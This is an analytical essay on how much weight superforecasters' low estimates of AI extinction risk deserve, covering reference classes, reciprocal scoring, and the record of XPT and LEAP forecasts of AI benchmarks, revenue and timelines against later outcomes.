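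People disagree about which past events to compare AI with, and they pick whichever comparison suits them. One commentator grouped predictions of superhuman AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. Hanson grouped AI with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had grown much faster than what came before, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which nothing went on as before. He calls trading such comparisons "reference class tennis" and prefers to reason about causes.

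Hanson replied under the post that he had never tried to end the argument by citing a base rate. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, and thought what matters is how well tested a forecaster's concepts are. Outside views use surface features that have proved useful elsewhere, while inside views use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference, which leave more room for error. He urged Yudkowsky to check how well other people had predicted using concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

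The Good Judgment Project's results also give some support to the outside view. Its forecasters had many possible comparisons for every question, and they chose well enough to win their forecasting tournament. But they learned within months whether they had chosen well, and nobody can get feedback that quickly on a forecast of extinction by 2100.

Yudkowsky is right that no single comparison has special authority here, but he says himself that his alternative, reasoning about causes, supports only weak and vague predictions in this area. That is as much a problem for someone who is 90% sure of doom as for someone who puts the chance at 0.38%.

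Uncertainty about what to compare AI to makes very low estimates of extinction risk hard to defend. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AI is like earlier technologies, and thinks it carries no risk of extinction if so. They think there is a 5% chance that it is more like the arrival of a more capable species, and would put the risk at 20% in that case. Their overall estimate should be 0.05 × 20%, or 1%, which is more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

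Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, has argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Tournaments mostly reward people for following the news closely and recognising that dramatic changes are rare. Those habits work well when surprises are small and frequent, but could mislead forecasters when a single extreme event matters more than everything else. Tetlock and colleagues also ask whether top forecasters have adapted to ordinary conditions in a way that leaves them more exposed to extreme events, but they don't have the data to answer the question.

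### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored and rewarded only if humanity survives, so the Brier score would always favour the lowest forecast. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and one who said 3% will score 0.0009. This difference is too small and too distant to make anyone work harder on their forecast.

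*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes supplementing ordinary scores with measures of how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. Its main method is reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two independent teams. Each forecaster then predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because their own best estimate is then also their best prediction of the other team's median.

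Karger and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after hard work, and they win only if all three agree. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable answer.

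Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, has passed one good test. The researchers randomly assigned people to different scoring methods on questions with checkable answers. People scored reciprocally were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no reward for accuracy. This shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort, but not that effort makes forecasts of events decades away accurate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be limited to forecasts of one to five years.

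The method also assumes that forecasters expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer. This assumption fails for AI risk, because participants in the XPT argued for four months without agreeing and so had little reason to expect agreement. A forecaster who wants the prize must then predict what the other team believes, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Defenders of the low figures can fairly count this in their favour, since understanding why others disagree is part of good judgment. But the result could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, which lets those with typical views predict the group well without special insight. Superforecasters made up just over half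 of the participants and mostly gave low figures, so this habit would have helped people who thought the risk was low and hurt those who thought it was high. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants did overestimate how worried others were, but that doesn't show they were wrong about AI.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters for knowing more than their peers. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read a useful article in a language that few others understand. If the other team hasn't seen the article, the forecaster will score best by ignoring it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

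This works for facts that people accept once they see them, but less well for technical judgments that most of the group rejects. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT, couldn't get his colleagues to look closely at recent progress in AI. Under pure reciprocal scoring, he would have earned more by forecasting as if he shared their doubts.

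## How superforecasters have done on AI questions

Within a few years, people can often score forecasts about what AI will be able to do, without waiting until 2100. Critics say superforecasters do badly on such questions.

### Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky made this criticism in 2021, in a written discussion with the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. He said superforecasters had already failed once, on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. As he remembered it, they had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning. He didn't claim to have done better, since he had bet in line with their forecast and changed his mind afterwards.

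A reader looked up the old forecasts and found that, on the day before the match, forecasters on Good Judgment's public website gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave it 64%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites, and that he remembered superforecasters in particular saying about 20%. He may have been thinking of an earlier surprise, AlphaGo's win over the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Forecasters seem to have raised their estimates sharply when that news came out in January. Nobody has produced a record of superforecasters as a group giving 20% just before the match. Even if they did give 20%, that one miss would show very little about their accuracy.

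In the same discussion, Christiano said he expected to beat superforecasters at most predictions about machine learning. He and Yudkowsky also chose to bet on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts his probability at less than 8% and Yudkowsky's at more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had scored high enough for gold. OpenAI tested its model under the same rules as the students, with two 4.5-hour exams and no tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

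Yudkowsky had given the result twice Christiano's probability, so someone who had trusted them equally should, in principle, now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have gained much less trust, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano accepted that even a twofold shift might be too much, since neither man had thought carefully about the question.

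In 2022, the superforecasters in the XPT answered a similar question and gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Christiano lost his bet with Yudkowsky, but his estimate was more than three times as high as theirs, which is consistent with his boast about machine learning.

### The first scored questions from the XPT

The Olympiad question was one of 38 XPT questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

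| Result reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally would then be more than 98% confident that the experts were the better guide to AI progress.

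But the results were not independent. All four were higher because language models improved faster than most people expected. If we count them as a single surprise, we should use the typical ratio of about 2.8 to 1 (the fourth root of 65), and the same person would end up only 74% confident. The right figure is probably between 74% and the earlier figure, and much nearer 74%. The experts also did badly, giving these results an average probability of only 24.6%.

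The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from a habit of expecting fast progress in their own field. On climate technology, the same habit made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In 2022, an outsider could not easily have known that optimism would make forecasts more accurate for AI but not for hydrogen.

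Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

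This result is weaker evidence against superforecasters than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Still, the result weakens the case for deferring to a single superforecaster over someone who just extends the trend on a graph.

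FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, but it measured accuracy across all subjects. We can't tell from this whether the people who were right about AI in particular were more worried about it.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. For one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

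### Forecasts against outcomes in 2025 and 2026

The XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and superforecasters might have learned from their mistakes since. LEAP, which began in 2025, offers a newer test. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is on LEAP's expert panel, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

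The table combines figures from Todd and from FRI's own reports. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 (higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
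| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| Time horizon measured by METR | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% by 2027 (other groups similar) | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |

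The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, the score experts had expected for the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The jump from one problem to five partly reflects luck, though Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%.

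The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them in the 25 years since the prize was announced. According to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), forecasters who gave low probabilities often started from that record, while those who gave high ones often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published an AI solution to it in September 2026, so the DeepMind statement was a better guide to the date than the base rate.

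Some forecasters had a better reason for a low figure. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, which these forecasters thought made the early dates almost impossible however good AI became. The question also doesn't count against superforecasters in particular, because experts and the public gave similar answers. AI researchers had been even further off in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, where the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

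Todd thinks his own forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate. He often chose a figure halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast. Superforecasters may have made the same mistake, since expecting unusual changes to fade is a sound habit on most questions.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks, but not on everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI and expected it to advance quickly. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was also close on a test of machine-learning research, but well below the result on a test of cybersecurity.

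The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that their forecast would still have been much too low with a current one. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress, projected yearly revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters' low revenue forecasts are therefore a weak reason to prefer AI specialists.

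Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The 421 people in the other survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Forecasters can correctly predict fast AI progress and still misjudge how quickly it will affect everything else.

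### How superforecasters have changed their minds

Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

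| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and closed about half the gap. On some questions they now expect faster progress than experts do. They gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts put the even chance at 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

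For comparison, in 2022 the superforecasters in the XPT gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The two forecasts use different definitions, so we can't say that the superforecasters' view moved by exactly 13 years.

Defenders can point out that good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, as these forecasters did. A critic can reply that they followed the news instead of anticipating it. If a group's forecasts of AI progress keep moving in the same direction, anyone who uses them should expect the next change to go that way too and adjust for it in advance.

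One recent example supports the critic. When LEAP asked when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, superforecasters predicted the earliest date of any group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. An AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench in July 2026.

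### Should anyone still defer to them?

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that superforecasters' views on AI and its risks should hardly change anyone's mind. He gives four main reasons to defer to someone.

1. They have a good record in the exact subject.
2. Their field strongly selects people for having correct beliefs about it, as mathematics does.
3. They consistently give sound arguments that change your mind.
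4. They are much more intelligent than you, and probably honest.

Larsen thinks superforecasters fail on all four. They have a poor record on AI benchmarks, and skill in geopolitics doesn't seem to carry over. He thinks becoming a superforecaster is a much weaker sign of general intelligence than becoming a mathematician or physicist, and no better than a perfect score on a university entrance exam. The superforecasters he has talked to seemed sensible but didn't know much about AI. They relied on arguments such as the low base rate of extinction from new technology, but he thinks it is better to compare AI to a new and more intelligent species.

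His claim about the benchmarks is well supported. He also doubted that superforecasters would have predicted AI companies' revenue well, and LEAP's results have since provided some support for that doubt, though specialists made larger errors a year earlier.

Larsen's point about arguments is weaker. He says he has spoken to only a few superforecasters about AI, and unfamiliarity with the case for AI risk can't explain all of their scepticism. Good Judgment's panel considered Carlsmith's detailed argument and still gave a median of about 1%. The sceptics in FRI's eight-week project, most of whom were superforecasters, could summarise the other side's case well. Many superforecasters may still be unfamiliar with the case and uninterested in it. A former Metaculus employee reports speaking to many skilled forecasters and finding that they often knew almost nothing about it and had no interest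 in it.

Larsen's standard for a good record would also rule out almost everyone. One person who replied to him pointed out that AI risk depends on regulation and how quickly people adopt AI, as well as on what it can do. Nobody has a proven record on all three. The same person accepted that the benchmark errors should lower our trust in superforecasters and raise it in the specialists who did better. But someone can correctly predict how quickly AI will pass tests and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

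This reply is fair, because the superforecasters' errors were about the speed of AI progress, which explains little of their low extinction estimate. When FRI asked the XPT superforecasters to assume that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median chance of extinction rose only to 1%. So correcting their forecasts of speed would still leave their estimate well below the experts'.

But the reply works only if superforecasters' errors about speed are unrelated to how they think about danger. They may have expected slow progress because they assume the future will resemble the past, and the same assumption would make them underestimate an unprecedented disaster. There is some evidence that forecasters underestimate dangerous abilities as well as test scores. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the mostly AI-focused respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of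 its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work. On the other hand, assuming the future will resemble the past gave the right answer about GDP and jobs.

Larsen also objects to deference in general. He argues that if everyone moves towards everyone else's view, fewer people think for themselves and mistakes spread through the group. He would rather people said what they had concluded from their own reasoning, even if this made them wrong more often. That is a good argument about what to say in a discussion, but a poor reason to ignore other people when deciding what to do. The person who replied to him suggested arguing from one's own view while letting other people's views affect one's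 actions.

The same person called part of Larsen's case circular, saying that Larsen judges superforecasters' arguments by his own view of how to reason about AI and then dismisses them because they disagree. Larsen answered that he was only applying his third reason for deferring, and that people can only use their own judgment to decide whether an argument is sound. He is right about that, but a test that relies on his own view will favour people who already share it, so he can't use it to find out whether that view is wrong.

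Disagreement can still be a legitimate reason to trust someone less. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the risk from AI is high, and thinks a panel of forecasters is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Before hearing the panel's answer, the person should expect it to be "low" with a probability of 34%, made up of 9% from a reliable panel and 25% from a useless one. If the panel does say the risk is low, the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to 9/34, or about 26%. But the chance that the risk is high should also fall, from 90% to about 79%. The reasoning becomes circular when someone lowers their trust in the panel but leaves their own estimate at 90%.
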